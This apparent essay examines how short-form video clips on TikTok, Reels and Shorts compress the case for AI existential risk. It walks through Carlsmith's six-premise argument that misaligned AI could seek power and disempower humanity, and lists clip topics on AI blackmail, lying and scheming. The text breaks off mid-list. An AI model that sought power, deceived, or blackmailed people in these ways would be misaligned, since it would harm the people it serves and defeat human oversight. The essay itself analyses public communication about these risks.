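# Short-form video and AI risk: what clips on TikTok, Reels and Shorts keep and lose of the argument

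## How short-video feeds work, and what the full argument for AI risk contains

Short-form video is vertical video made for a scrolling feed on a phone, usually under a minute long and at most a few minutes. *The Short Video Format* (Guerra, 2026) dates the format's beginnings to 2013, when the app Vine let people post six-second loops. TikTok followed in 2017, Instagram added Reels in 2020 and YouTube added Shorts in 2021. Dance, comedy and cooking fill much of these feeds, but journalists, teachers, politicians and scientists also post there. Some videos discuss existential risk from artificial intelligence, which is the risk that AI leads to human extinction or to humanity permanently losing control of its future.

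The written case for AI risk fills whole books. A clip (one short-form video, whether made for the feed or cut from something longer) has room for perhaps 150 spoken words. To judge what a clip leaves out, it helps to know how software decides which clips people see, because creators write with that in mind. It also helps to have one complete version of the argument to compare the clip with.

### How the feeds choose videos

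A recommendation feed is a stream of videos that software picks based on a viewer's past behaviour. TikTok describes how its version, the For You feed, works in *Introduction to the TikTok recommendation system*. The software starts with a large pool of videos that have passed moderation. For each one, it estimates how likely the viewer is to like, share, comment on, finish or skip it, or to watch it for a certain length of time. It combines those estimates into a score, sorts the pool by score, and replaces videos that are too similar to their neighbours. Its inputs are what the viewer recently watched, finished, liked or skipped, what people with similar habits did, and facts about the video such as its length, hashtags and soundtrack.

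TikTok keeps the exact weights secret, but *How TikTok recommends videos #ForYou* (TikTok, 2023) gives some examples. It lists watching a longer video from beginning to end as a strong signal, and the viewer and creator living in the same country as a weak one. A new user's first likes, comments and replays shape their early feed. An account's follower count and past successes do not directly affect the ranking, so an unknown person's first clip about AI can in principle reach as many people as a celebrity's.

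Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested parts of this from outside in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, using TikTok accounts run by software. Some accounts watched every video they were shown on one topic (cooking, fitness or sports betting) and skipped everything else within two seconds. The team then made several copies of those accounts, including their viewing history, so that the copies differed only in what they did next. Some copies skipped the topic from then on. Others pressed "Not Interested", a button reached by a long press or through the Share menu. Both reduced the number of videos on the topic, and the button usually reduced it more. But when accounts went back to watching the topic, many of their feeds filled up with it again.

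So watching is enough, and users do not have to like, follow or agree with anything. Kaplan and colleagues did not test AI clips, but if the same holds for them, someone who watches a frightening clip to the end in disbelief sends much the same signal as someone who is convinced by it. However, the feed probably does not respond instantly. In *Counting How the Seconds Count*, Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026) analysed over 2.65 million videos from viewing histories that TikTok users donated. Recommendations became more personalised over the months, but they did not reflect a user's most recent action. The data predate TikTok's change of US ownership and its new terms of January 2026, so the American feed may work differently now.

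Instagram appears to use similar signals. The marketing site SAJ Media reports that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, named three in January 2025: watch time, likes per person reached, and private-message shares per person reached. Instagram's own guidance, *Helping creators of all sizes break through*, adds that a reel can spread further if it keeps resonating as its audience broadens. YouTube Shorts is the same kind of feed, which Guerra describes as using machine-learning models to predict what people want to see from their past behavior.

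The opening seconds therefore matter a lot. A viewer who swipes away early cannot finish the video, replay it or send it to a friend, and the swipe itself counts against it. Guerra cites a finding by Salminen and colleagues (2024) that 82.5% of users stopped watching TikTok advertisements within the first quarter. The videos averaged 56.7 seconds, so a quarter is about 14 seconds, or 35 words of speech. People are surely quicker to leave an advertisement than a video they find interesting, so the figure is pessimistic for other clips. Still, if a creator leaves the important step until the end, only a small part of the audience will hear it.

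### How long a clip can be, and who is watching

The platforms now allow much more than a minute. YouTube counts square or vertical videos of up to three minutes as Shorts if they were uploaded on or after 15 October 2024 (the change came in December 2025 for official artist channels). TikTok lets people record for up to ten minutes in the app, according to Guerra, and the e-commerce company Shopify gives a limit of 60 minutes for uploads. Instagram lets people record reels of up to 20 minutes, but it recommends only those under three, according to the trade publication Social Media Today. Longer reels therefore go mostly to people who already follow the account. Gamble's *Instagram Expands Reels Length to 3 Minutes Following Creator Feedback* quotes Mosseri saying that creators had found the earlier 90-second limit "just too short".

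TikTok has also paid for longer videos. In February 2023 it announced its Creativity Program, which let creators earn money from videos longer than one minute and took effect in the United States that May. Corso, Pierri and de Francisci Morales (2025), in *Conspiracy Theories and Where to Find Them on TikTok*, compared videos from the month before with videos from the month after. The median length rose from 13.4 seconds to 14.7. One month is a short time for habits to change, and the rule matters mainly to people who hope to earn a living from their videos. A one-minute clip in 2023 was still about four times as long as the typical TikTok video, which had room for about 37 spoken words.

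TikTok reports more than a billion monthly users worldwide, and Masood and colleagues cite estimates of 82 million daily users in the United States in 2025 and nearly an hour a day per user. Fewer people use it for news. Corso and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center figure that 17% of American adults, nearly half of the country's TikTok users, regularly get news on the platform. The figure dates from January 2025 at the latest and doesn't cover Reels or Shorts. It also excludes everyone under 18, a serious gap because TikTok, as Guerra notes, is most popular among the young. The share of young people who get news from these feeds is probably well above 17%.

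### Carlsmith's six premises

There are several arguments that AI could end in catastrophe. Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set out one of them with unusual care in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The paper is about misaligned AI systems, which pursue aims that their makers or users did not intend, and in particular those that try to gain power over people.

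The argument rests on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. A system that makes plans and understands its situation would therefore have a reason to gain and keep power, whatever its goal. This would make losing control of such a system different from an ordinary accident. Carlsmith observes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to avoid being cleaned up. He turns the worry into six premises, all with a deadline of 2070, and gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true.

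| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (science, strategy, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over humans would achieve. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that are still superficially attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
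| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with severe effects (say, over $1 trillion of damage). | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% estimates lower the total most. On premise 3, he expects alignment to be difficult because current machine learning searches for systems that score well on some measurable test, and developers neither directly control nor understand the objectives of the resulting system. But he also thinks that training hard against any visible power-seeking might help a lot, that testing should expose many problems before release, and that companies would have liability and public anger to fear. On premise 5, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the disempowerment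 of everyone, and that a world that had suffered the first might act in time to prevent the second.

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that artificial agents are likely to seek power. Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems do not establish this. His criticism means that the power-seeking step should not be taken as proved, but it does not refute Carlsmith's premises, which rest on informal reasoning about what power is useful for.

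The product was about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%, but he did not revise the six separate figures. He had never treated any of them as firm. With low and high guesses for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The figures are not current forecasts. The 65% on premise 1, for example, came from a view of AI progress formed by 2021, and the field has moved a long way since. The list of steps has held up better than the numbers. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps its own claims onto the same premises and adds the precondition that some systems will know they are AI systems and know whether they are in training or in use.

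### The objection to multiplying

The most damaging criticism concerns the arithmetic. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, makes it in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Soares thinks that 5% is far too low, and that the method helped make it so. If someone splits a claim into *n* steps and tries to sound reasonably unsure about each, the product of the probabilities will tend towards 1 in 2*ⁿ*. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. The answer then depends more on the number of steps than on anything about AI. Soares calls this the multi-stage fallacy.

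His cure has two parts. The first is to let the later probabilities become extreme. If the early steps come true, some common cause (weak institutions, say, or very rapid progress) may well be driving them, and the same cause would push the later ones along. The second is to try the exercise from the other end. Perhaps survival also needs several things at once: twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Someone who gave those 50%, 75% and 60% would arrive at a 22.5% chance of survival, having been just as modest at every step. (These are illustrative numbers; Soares does not hold them.)

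Carlsmith anticipated some of this. In his report, he warns of the bias and calls his estimate a lower bound, since catastrophe could also happen in ways that violate one of the premises. An appendix repeats the calculation with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again gets about 5%. That is weak reassurance because, as he more or less concedes, he already knew the six-premise answer. His better reply, in the exchange with Soares, is that multiplying is correct for claims that really do require many things to happen, such as being struck by lightning during a shark attack just after winning the lottery. The skill lies in dividing an argument at its real uncertainties. He did grant that premises 4 and 5 might be more closely linked than his figures implied.

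Soares's own guesses for the six premises multiply to about 69%. Rohin Shah, who filled in numbers for the *Alignment Newsletter* without first looking at the originals, got 3%. Both accept the list as a sensible way to divide the question, but their results differ by a factor of more than twenty. I would therefore not rely much on the product, and a clip that quotes only "5%" or "10%" passes on the weakest part of the report. The objection to multiplying doesn't stop readers from using the premises to see exactly where they disagree.

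### Six premises in one minute

At an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, all six premises do fit into a one-minute clip. This script is exactly 150 words long:

> Some researchers think AI could permanently take control from humans. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith laid out one version of the argument in 2021, in six steps. First, by 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at things like science, strategy and persuasion, makes its own plans, and understands how power works. Second, companies and governments have strong reasons to build it. Third, making such AI safe is much harder than making AI that's dangerous but tempting to release. Fourth, people release some of the dangerous kind, and it seeks power nobody meant it to have, doing over a trillion dollars of damage. Fifth, the power grab grows until nearly all of humanity has lost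 control for good. Sixth, this loss of control ruins humanity's future. Each step depends on the one before, so if any one fails, this argument fails.

It works poorly as video, because at the 14-second mark, when most of those advertisement viewers had left, the speaker has only just reached "the best humans" in step one. It also leaves out a good deal, although it includes every step of the argument. Compression, the shortening of a longer case into a clip, can remove an argument's premises, reasons, evidence or caveats, and each loss leaves the viewer worse off in a different way.

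The script keeps all six premises, the steps that the conclusion needs, in blunter words, but it is four times as long as the typical TikTok video of 2023. Here is a version in 34 words, or just under 14 seconds: "We're building machines smarter than we are. They'll want power, because power helps with any goal. Nobody yet knows how to reliably stop that. So we could lose control of our future for good." This version is livelier, but it omits the incentives, the decision to release a dangerous system and the chance to recover after a first disaster. Companies, governments and voters could step in at those points, and a viewer who never hears of them may reasonably conclude that the outcome depends on the machines alone. Carlsmith faced the same problem when he shortened his own report, first to less than half its length and then to a single passage. That passage opens with the image of people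 building something like a second advanced species and omits the numbered steps.

Reasons explain why anyone should believe a premise. The one-minute script doesn't explain why dangerous AI "goes after power", so viewers may assume it is malicious, like robots in films. The missing reason takes 24 words: "Whatever goal a system has, money, computers and staying switched on help it get there, so it has a reason to go after them." The script's last three sentences, which tell viewers that the argument fails if one step fails and who made the argument, also take 24 words, and a one-minute video doesn't have room for both. This is only one reason for one premise, and the considerations against premises 3 and 5 would need a separate minute.

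Evidence means observations that bear on the premises. To support the claim that minds better than ours are possible, Carlsmith compares neurons, which fire at most some hundreds of times a second, with computer chips, which run at around two billion cycles a second. On whether a first disaster would make governments take the risk seriously, Soares cites the response to the coronavirus pandemic, which he thinks changed little, and Carlsmith responds with the reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. Much of the argument rests on judgement, but the script includes no evidence of this kind, so viewers cannot tell which steps rest on observation and which on one person's judgement.

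The report includes many caveats: the numbers are unstable, the premises are imprecise, detailed visions of the future are usually wrong, and the people its author talks to most about AI risk are mostly already worried about it. The objection to multiplying the probabilities is too intricate for a clip that also covers anything else. But the main caveat, "This is one researcher's guess from 2021, and he's changed it since," takes less than five seconds to say, so any clip with time to quote his number also has time for the caveat.

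## What 25,000 AI videos on TikTok and YouTube were about

How clips present the argument for existential risk matters more if people see such clips often. The most useful count so far is *Memes > Doom*, which the Substack newsletter Free Systems published in June 2026. It covers about 25,000 AI videos posted on TikTok and YouTube in 2026, which together have over 2 billion views, or about 80,000 each on average.

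The team searched for videos using keywords tied to positive or negative feelings about AI, and transcribed them with the speech-recognition program Whisper. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, then classified the videos in successive passes. The first pass filtered for relevance and for the video's stance on AI. The second repeated the check under stricter rules, dropping doubtful videos to avoid keeping wrong ones. The last gave each remaining video a topic from a fixed list. People checked samples by hand to set the thresholds. The team weighted each topic by its reach, so one video with a million views counts as much as a hundred with ten thousand each.

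After watching many of the videos, the team decided that "positive" and "negative" were poor names for the two sides and called them "adopters" and "resisters" instead. Many of the adopting videos simply show somebody using AI, without making a case for it. Adopting videos outnumbered resisting ones by about 3 to 1. The last column of the table combines that ratio with the published percentages.

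| Side | Topic | Share of that side | Share of both sides together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | AI memes and effects | 43% | 32% |
| Adopters | Career and productivity | 25% | 19% |
| Adopters | Creative tools | 15% | 11% |
| Adopters | Education and learning | 8% | 6% |
| Adopters | AI companionship | 4% | 3% |
| Adopters | Breakthrough science | 1% | 0.8% |
| Resisters | Creative theft | 22% | 5.5% |
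| Resisters | Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% | 4.8% |
| Resisters | Job displacement | 13% | 3.3% |
| Resisters | General hostility ("I hate AI") | 13% | 3.3% |
| Resisters | Existential risk | 8% | 2% |
| Resisters | Energy and data centres | 6% | 1.5% |

The topics add up to 96% of the adopters' side but only 81% of the resisters'. Free Systems does not account for the remainder.

### Job tips, advertisements and hype

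The biggest category is videos like dancing pandas and compilations of strange AI-generated scenes. Career and productivity videos are closer to what people usually mean by hype, which is presenting AI as overwhelmingly powerful or profitable, now or very soon. A TikTok titled "job search just became unfair" fits that description well. Another video in the category makes a much more modest claim: its creator used ChatGPT to plan a way out of debt. Free Systems sorted the videos by topic and did not grade how extravagant they were, so its table has no figure for the share that was hype. The popular promises in the table are personal ones, and scientific breakthroughs, which AI companies tend to put first, hardly appear.

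These videos lend some support to the argument that AI poses an existential risk, though their creators presumably don't intend it. Carlsmith's second premise is that there are strong incentives to build very capable AI, and a feed full of people getting ahead with today's AI makes that easy to believe.

Some of these videos have a commercial purpose. *It's not about laziness, it's about efficiency* (Literat, De Saint Laurent and colleagues, 2026) examined 980 American TikTok posts from July 2023 to June 2024 that matched both "AI" and "college". About 49% were advertisements for AI tools, and the vast majority of those lacked the label that TikTok requires. Typically, a young person who claimed to be a student demonstrated an app in a dorm room or library and promised better grades, faster work or essays that no detector would catch. Only 18% were ordinary posts about AI and education. Explicit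 worries about AI's dark side were "surprisingly rare", and the most prominent concerned data privacy. The posts are two or three years old and cover one narrow subject. But Free Systems does not separate advertisements from users' own videos, so an unknown part of its 25% for career and productivity could be marketing.

The lean towards practical uses dates from soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Seeing ChatGPT Through Students' Eyes* (Haensch, Herklotz and colleagues, 2023) examined the 100 most-liked English TikToks with the hashtag #chatgpt, collected on 7 February 2023. Together they had about 250 million views. One researcher classified all 100 by hand and a second reclassified 54, with close agreement. Of the 100 videos, 53 were promotional, 18 were comic and 12 were critical. Half of the critical videos treated AI detectors as a threat to students who used ChatGPT, and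 one showed the chatbot getting an answer wrong. Another ten dealt with the future of society, a category that did not separate hopeful videos from fearful ones. The data are now old, and the study had no category for existential risk.

### What the resisters object to

Creative theft is the most common complaint and the best organised. On TikTok, people who make it gather under hashtags such as #noAI and #stopAIart, encourage one another to commission human artists, and coordinate requests to take down AI-generated work. The deepfake videos include many news reports, along with practical advice such as a three-finger test for exposing scammers on a video call. The videos expressing general hostility are cruder, such as a TikTok titled "ai disgusts me, anyone who uses it is immoral".

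The videos about jobs often concern one person's own work. For example, a gaming creator called camman18 posted "IM BEING REPLACED BY AI". Many blame someone, such as Mark Zuckerberg or "Silicon Valley tech bros". On TikTok, they often deal with manual and service jobs, while AI companies have mostly warned about office work. The videos often include the line "our generation is cooked", meaning finished.

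That line sounds like doom, although Free Systems classifies it under employment. Here, a doom clip is one that presents AI as leading to human extinction, loss of control or social collapse. A video about a whole generation without a future might fit that definition, unlike one about a single lost job. Even if every video in the existential-risk and job categories counted as a doom clip, doom clips would make up 21% of the resisters' side and about 5% of the total.

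### Hinton, Ultron and demons

Many of the most popular existential-risk videos are plain footage of well-known people, such as the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, or summaries of what such people think. A clip cut from an interview relies on the speaker's standing. The fear of someone who helped invent the technology is some evidence for the risk, and a viewer with no technical training may reasonably give it weight. But viewers hear his reasons only if the editor chose a passage that contains them. Someone who has seen only the alarming sentence can't tell which of Carlsmith's six premises Hinton accepts, or how he would answer a person who rejects one.

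Free Systems describes a second example, titled "EXPERTS WARN OF DANGER IF ANTHROPIC'S NEW MODEL GETS INTO THE WRONG HANDS!", as an edit featuring Ultron, the Marvel robot villain that tries to wipe out humanity. The model was Mythos. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic at first judged models of this class too dangerous to release because they were better at finding cybersecurity weaknesses, and it tightly controlled access in April. The title is about people misusing a tool, which is roughly what the company feared, whereas Ultron is a machine with hostile aims of its own. Restricting who can use a model helps against criminals but does much less about a model that is itself misaligned. A viewer could easily conclude that Anthropic had built something like Ultron and restricted access to it for that reason.

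Fortune reports that Anthropic released a Mythos-tier model called Fable 5 to the general public on 9 June. Anyone who saw the clip after that would have got a warning about a decision the company had already partly reversed.

The third example is a TikTok titled "Watch out for AI, it can be very demonic". Judging by the title, it blames malice even more than the Ultron edit does, whereas Carlsmith's argument doesn't require AI to be malicious. A viewer who believes AI is demonic has little reason to ask whether its developers tested it properly, and the obvious response is to stay away from it. The video would count towards the total for existential risk even though it contains hardly any of the argument.

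### Existential risk at about 2% of the total

Existential risk makes up 8% of the resisters' side, and the resisters, outnumbered 3 to 1, make up a quarter of the whole, so existential risk is 2% of the total. Two per cent of 2 billion views would be around 40 million, or fewer if the filters removed videos with many views.

This calculation assumes that the 3-to-1 ratio compares views. Free Systems weights its topics by reach, but it writes that adopting videos "outnumber" resisting ones, which sounds like a count of videos. The two ratios can differ: in the 2023 sample, promotional TikToks outnumbered critical ones by 4.4 to 1 but had only 3.3 times as many views. Existential risk would have 3.2% of views if resisting videos in 2026 drew twice as many views each as adopting ones, and 1.1% if they drew half as many.

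The sum also leaves out videos that take no side. A neutral news report about a new model would ordinarily count as an AI video, and including such reports would lower the share. But the share could also be higher, because a video that moves from lost jobs to human extinction may be counted under jobs, and some AI enthusiasts also talk about extinction. A range of 1% to 3% seems reasonable, and a second significant digit would be meaningless.

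A single popular video can also change the figure. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that one video on Species, Drew Spartz's YouTube channel about AI safety, reached 10 million views. Adding one more video with that many views to the sample would raise existential risk's share of all viewing from 2% to about 2.5%, and its share of viewing on the resisters' side from 8% to nearly 10%.

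The 2% share of videos about AI is an average. Because feeds follow what each person watches, many people probably see almost no doom clips and a smaller number see them daily. Free Systems counted videos and views, not viewers, so its data can't show how large either group is.

### How the sample shapes the result

The first concern is the search terms. The team looked for words that express liking or disliking AI, so the balance between the two sides depends partly on how many words of each sort it used, and the article does not list them. Keyword searches can also return irrelevant posts. Literat and colleagues' search returned 3,374 posts, 1,160 of them from two accounts, and none of the posts they checked from those accounts had anything to do with AI or college. After they removed both accounts, 19% of the posts they analysed were still off the subject. Free Systems' filters should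 catch most irrelevant videos, but they can't recover relevant ones that the search missed, such as a calm two-minute explanation of misalignment.

The memes are a bigger problem for the 3-to-1 ratio. A reader commenting under the article objected that counting them as adoption confuses form with content, because making a panda dance with AI shows that someone uses the tool but says little about what they think of it. That seems right. Without the memes, enthusiasm has a modest lead of about 1.7 to 1, and existential risk rises to about 3% of what is left.

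The number of memes one could count also has no obvious limit. Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* found that 59% of the videos served to a new TikTok account were AI slop, meaning low-quality AI-generated material, about three times the rate for a new YouTube user. Kapwing sells video-editing software and has a commercial interest in human-made content, as The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* notes. Its reviewers also judged by eye what counted as slop. But if the true figure is at least half as high, the size of Free Systems' largest category depends heavily on which AI-made videos happened to mention AI.

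Another commenter objected more generally that people who watch a video don't necessarily endorse it. Feeds push AI videos at people who didn't ask for them, some people watch to sneer, and a video with 2 million views still counts as adoption even if its comment section is full of complaints. On this reading, the ratio may measure what creators find worthwhile to produce. The objection applies equally to doom clips, since some of their viewers found them ridiculous.

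Other evidence does suggest that the public is more concerned about immediate problems. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that people in its research ranked existential risk lowest among their concerns about AI, behind job losses and the effect on human relationships. This finding is more believable because the foundation presumably hoped for a different one. *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025), a thematic analysis of AI videos, also found that future-oriented material appealed to a niche audience, while privacy, jobs and misinformation had wider appeal. If so, existential risk probably makes up a larger share of the videos people upload than of the videos they watch, and weighting by reach hides some of those uploads.

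### Long videos, missing Reels and a later surge

Free Systems' worst defect as a source on short clips is that it pools all of YouTube, including long videos. One of its examples is a YouTube video called "Godfather of AI: We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes!", and it identifies the speaker as Hinton. The title is nearly the same as that of The Diary Of A CEO's *Creator of AI* (2025), a podcast interview from 18 December 2025 that lasts an hour and 40 minutes. The guest was Yoshua Bengio, who is also called a "Godfather of AI". The similar titles don't prove that the videos are the same, and the YouTube video may be a later excerpt. But if it is the full interview, the example has the wrong speaker, predates the 2026 cut-off and is a hundred times as long as a typical one-minute clip.

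*Audience Engagement with Political Messaging on YouTube Shorts* (Narkar et al., 2025) compared Shorts with long videos across 38,838 videos from 100 political channels. The Shorts got more views and likes but fewer comments, and they were more toxic and considerably more polarised. If the same is true of AI videos, doom and hype are both likely to be stronger in Shorts than in the pooled sample. The platforms also differ. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) compared how several channels present language models in health and found a significantly more positive tone on YouTube than on the others. A combined figure for TikTok and YouTube may therefore describe neither well.

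The 25,000 videos include none from Instagram, and there appears to be no 2026 content analysis that isolates AI videos on Reels or Shorts. Tina Law, a sociologist at UC Davis, is assembling a database of more than 50,000 YouTube videos about AI from 2019 to 2025, according to the university. Her preliminary finding is that the content is highly diverse, but the database covers YouTube as a whole, not Shorts specifically.

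The Free Systems sample also ends before September 2026, when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that his post drew over 110 million views on X. That is nearly three times the roughly 40 million views of all the existential-risk videos in the sample, although glancing at a text post takes much less attention than watching a minute of video. A new count would probably put existential risk above 8% of the resisters' side, at least for that autumn.

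## A TikTok channel of AI safety interview clips, and the dispute over its worth

Many of the popular existential-risk videos in the Free Systems sample show well-known people talking. Michaël Trazzi began posting clips like these every day in July 2025. He asked the public to fund the work and published his costs, methods and view counts, so his channel is unusually easy to examine. The channel also started a dispute over how much a minute of short video is worth.

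Trazzi had worked as a machine-learning engineer and directed a documentary about SB 1047, a proposed AI safety law in California. Trazzi (2025) argued in *Why I'm Posting AI-Safety-Related Clips On TikTok* that most outreach about AI risk targeted people who watch long YouTube videos and missed the younger people who get their information from TikTok. In the four weeks to 10 August, his clips drew about 1.3 million views across TikTok and YouTube. He then asked for $40,000 on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects and argue about them in public, to keep going full time for the remaining 20 weeks of the year. He later lowered the request to $29,700 because he expected other funding.

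### Finding, cutting and paying for the clips

Trazzi looked for new interviews with people such as Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. He tried to post clips soon after an interview came out because he thought the feeds favoured fresh material. He said he spent five or six hours a day searching podcasts for good passages and another two or three editing. He reframed horizontal footage for an upright screen, tried different captions, repaired the sound and subtitles, and checked the result on several devices. He cut three to five clips a day and posted the best one to three.

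The channel cost $2,000 a week, or about $100,000 a year. One commenter on Manifund calculated that this came to $100 to $300 per clip and called it "weirdly expensive". Trazzi replied that a few clips bring in most of the views, so the average matters more than the price of a clip that fails. He expected to pay about $4 per thousand views if things went well, compared with $5 to $15 for TikTok advertisements.

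Marcus Abramovitch, who recommends grants through Manifund, was not persuaded. He guessed that students, or people in cheaper countries, could have four to five times the impact for the same money. Trazzi answered that a new channel can take months to find an audience, or never find one, and that few people understand both AI and short-video editing. Drew Spartz, who runs the Species channel, supported Trazzi and ranked him among the five most knowledgeable of the hundred or so people he had talked to about this kind of work. Abramovitch's estimate was not based on the record of a cheaper channel, but it was fair to question the cost, because Trazzi spent much of his day listening to podcasts, and a volunteer who already listened to them could have saved him some of that time.

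### Which clips travelled

Trazzi sorted his clips into three kinds: fully about AI safety, partly or indirectly about it, and "AI is a big deal". He prioritized clips fully about safety when he thought they could reach many people. He meant the broader clips to bring in viewers who might later see the ones about safety. The table gives the views he reported in August and September 2025, though he did not categorize every clip.

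| Clip | Trazzi's category | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, on automation, AI agents and self-improving AI within one or two years | Not given | 1.2 million |
| Sam Altman on ChatGPT logs not being private in a lawsuit | "AI is a big deal" | 600,000 |
| Sam Altman on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users | Partly about safety | 400,000 |
| Why workers cannot retrain once AI takes all the jobs | Not given | 300,000 |
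| Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, on Anthropic's blackmail results | Fully about safety | 176,000 |
| Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, on AI doing all human jobs and the need for honest superintelligence | Partly about safety | 156,000 |
| Tristan Harris on AI systems lying and scheming | Not given | 109,000 |
| A former Google chief executive on AI disrupting the world order | Not given | 80,000 |
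| Eliezer Yudkowsky on everyone dying if anyone builds superintelligence | Not given | 68,000 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, on very rapid AI progress | Fully about safety | 55,000 |
| Civilisation ending when machines do all the work | Not given | 13,000 |

Schmidt's clip had almost 18 times as many views as Yudkowsky's, and Altman's on privacy had almost nine times as many. Nathan Metzger, another commenter, complained that some of the most-watched clips didn't really touch on AI safety. He was right about the privacy clip, since none of Carlsmith's six premises depends on whether a court can demand someone's chat logs. The Schmidt clip comes closer, because AI agents and self-improving AI both bear on the first premise, about what people will be able to build.

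The table is only weak evidence that people would rather hear about automation than extinction. The former Google chief executive in the 80,000-view clip is presumably Schmidt again, and if so, one of his clips got 15 times as many views as another. Harris's clip about AI systems that lie and scheme got more views than Schmidt's clip about the world order. When similar clips vary this much, a single comparison between Schmidt and Yudkowsky can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the speaker, the editing or luck. These are also mostly clips that Trazzi chose to highlight, and the ones that failed would be at least as informative.

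### What a cut interview loses

An interview clip keeps the speaker's exact words, so it avoids the misunderstandings a summary can introduce. But it loses the surrounding context, such as a definition given ten minutes earlier or a follow-up question that made the speaker qualify the claim.

Trazzi describes the Yudkowsky clip in one line as claiming that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and that researchers won't solve the alignment problem in the next couple of years. The clip itself may contain more. But a viewer who came away with only those two claims would have the conclusion of the argument and something like Carlsmith's third premise, on the difficulty of making AI safe. The first claim is conditional on someone building superintelligence, so it leaves out the first two premises, about whether people can and will build such systems. The viewer would also miss the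 steps between an unsolved technical problem and everyone dying, and the chance that a first disaster leads governments to act.

The viewer would also hear no reason why such a system would seek power, and no evidence that alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky believes. Yudkowsky, whose book with Nate Soares is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doesn't express doubts that an editor could cut. The useful caveat would be that other people who take the risk seriously put it far lower, as Carlsmith did. A full interview with Yudkowsky might not include that either, unless the host brought it up.

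Austin Chen of Manifund, who gave the project a small amount of money, asked how far anyone can shape a message by choosing clips instead of creating them. Trazzi conceded that shaping it deeply would require original videos. He saw his work as finding strong passages that the interviewers lacked the time, interest or skill to package for TikTok.

Clips like these can hold a fair amount of argument, because many of them are long for the format. Of Trazzi's ten most popular TikToks, four ran for less than a minute, two for one to two minutes, two for two to three, and two for three to four. A three-minute clip has room for about 450 words, enough to state all six premises and give a reason for most of them. People use more words to make a point in conversation than in a script, but three minutes is long enough for a speaker to make a claim and defend it.

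Trazzi reported that TikTok's newer recommendation system didn't promote clips of 10 to 20 seconds. However, the ten clips are his successes, so they don't show that long clips usually do better than short ones.

### An older audience, and a strong first month

The channel reached an older audience than Trazzi had set out to find. According to figures he posted in September, 88% of his TikTok viewers were over 25 and 61% were over 35, which he noted was surprising. A third were in the United States, and more than half were in high-income countries. He had asked for money partly to reach young people who might take up careers in AI safety, and gave the example of Alice Blair, who had left MIT for such a job. Blair replied that TikTok could not have reached her.

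An audience of adults in rich countries may still be worth having, because most of them can vote and many make decisions about AI at work. The age figures support Cameron Holmes's suggestion, made in response to Trazzi's post, that most of the benefit would come from wider public awareness and that the project should lean towards that goal.

The first month went very well by Trazzi's own targets. He had aimed for 6.5 million views by the end of the year, or 10 million in the best case, which would take 500,000 a week. On Manifund, he reported 2.6 million views for the first two weeks of the grant and 2.4 million for the next two. He described this as on track for the best case, but it was about two and a half times that pace. A thousand views cost $1.60, compared with the $4 he had hoped for. His TikTok following rose from 2,000 to 18,000, against a target of 15,000. The Schmidt clip accounted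 for almost half the views in the first two weeks, so a month without such a hit would have looked quite different.

The updates stop at 7 September 2025. In January 2026 Trazzi released *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race*, a 22-minute documentary about a protest he had joined at Google DeepMind. He also joined the Frame fellowship, a programme for people who communicate about AI safety. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, an account of that programme, credits him with organising a March 2026 protest of more than 200 people outside Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. According to that account, he plans to turn the campaign behind the protest, Stop the AI Race, into a lasting movement, and his next target is a protest of 1,000 people. His most prominent work since the updates stopped has therefore been a longer film and street protests. He may simply have wanted to do something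 else, so the change doesn't show that the clips had failed.

### The viewer-minute formula

Views are a poor way to compare a TikTok clip with a 40-minute video. Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed a common unit, modelled on the way charity evaluators compare health programmes:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment of message

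The result is then divided by the cost, which includes the creator's time at a market salary even if nobody paid it. The first three terms give the minutes that people actually spent watching. The other three are judgements:

- **Audience** is 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population, and higher for people with more influence or money, or at a turning point in their careers.
- **Fidelity** is about how well the message gets across. The standard is the average video by Robert Miles, a long-established YouTuber on AI safety. If one minute of Miles is worth ten minutes of another channel, that channel scores 0.1.
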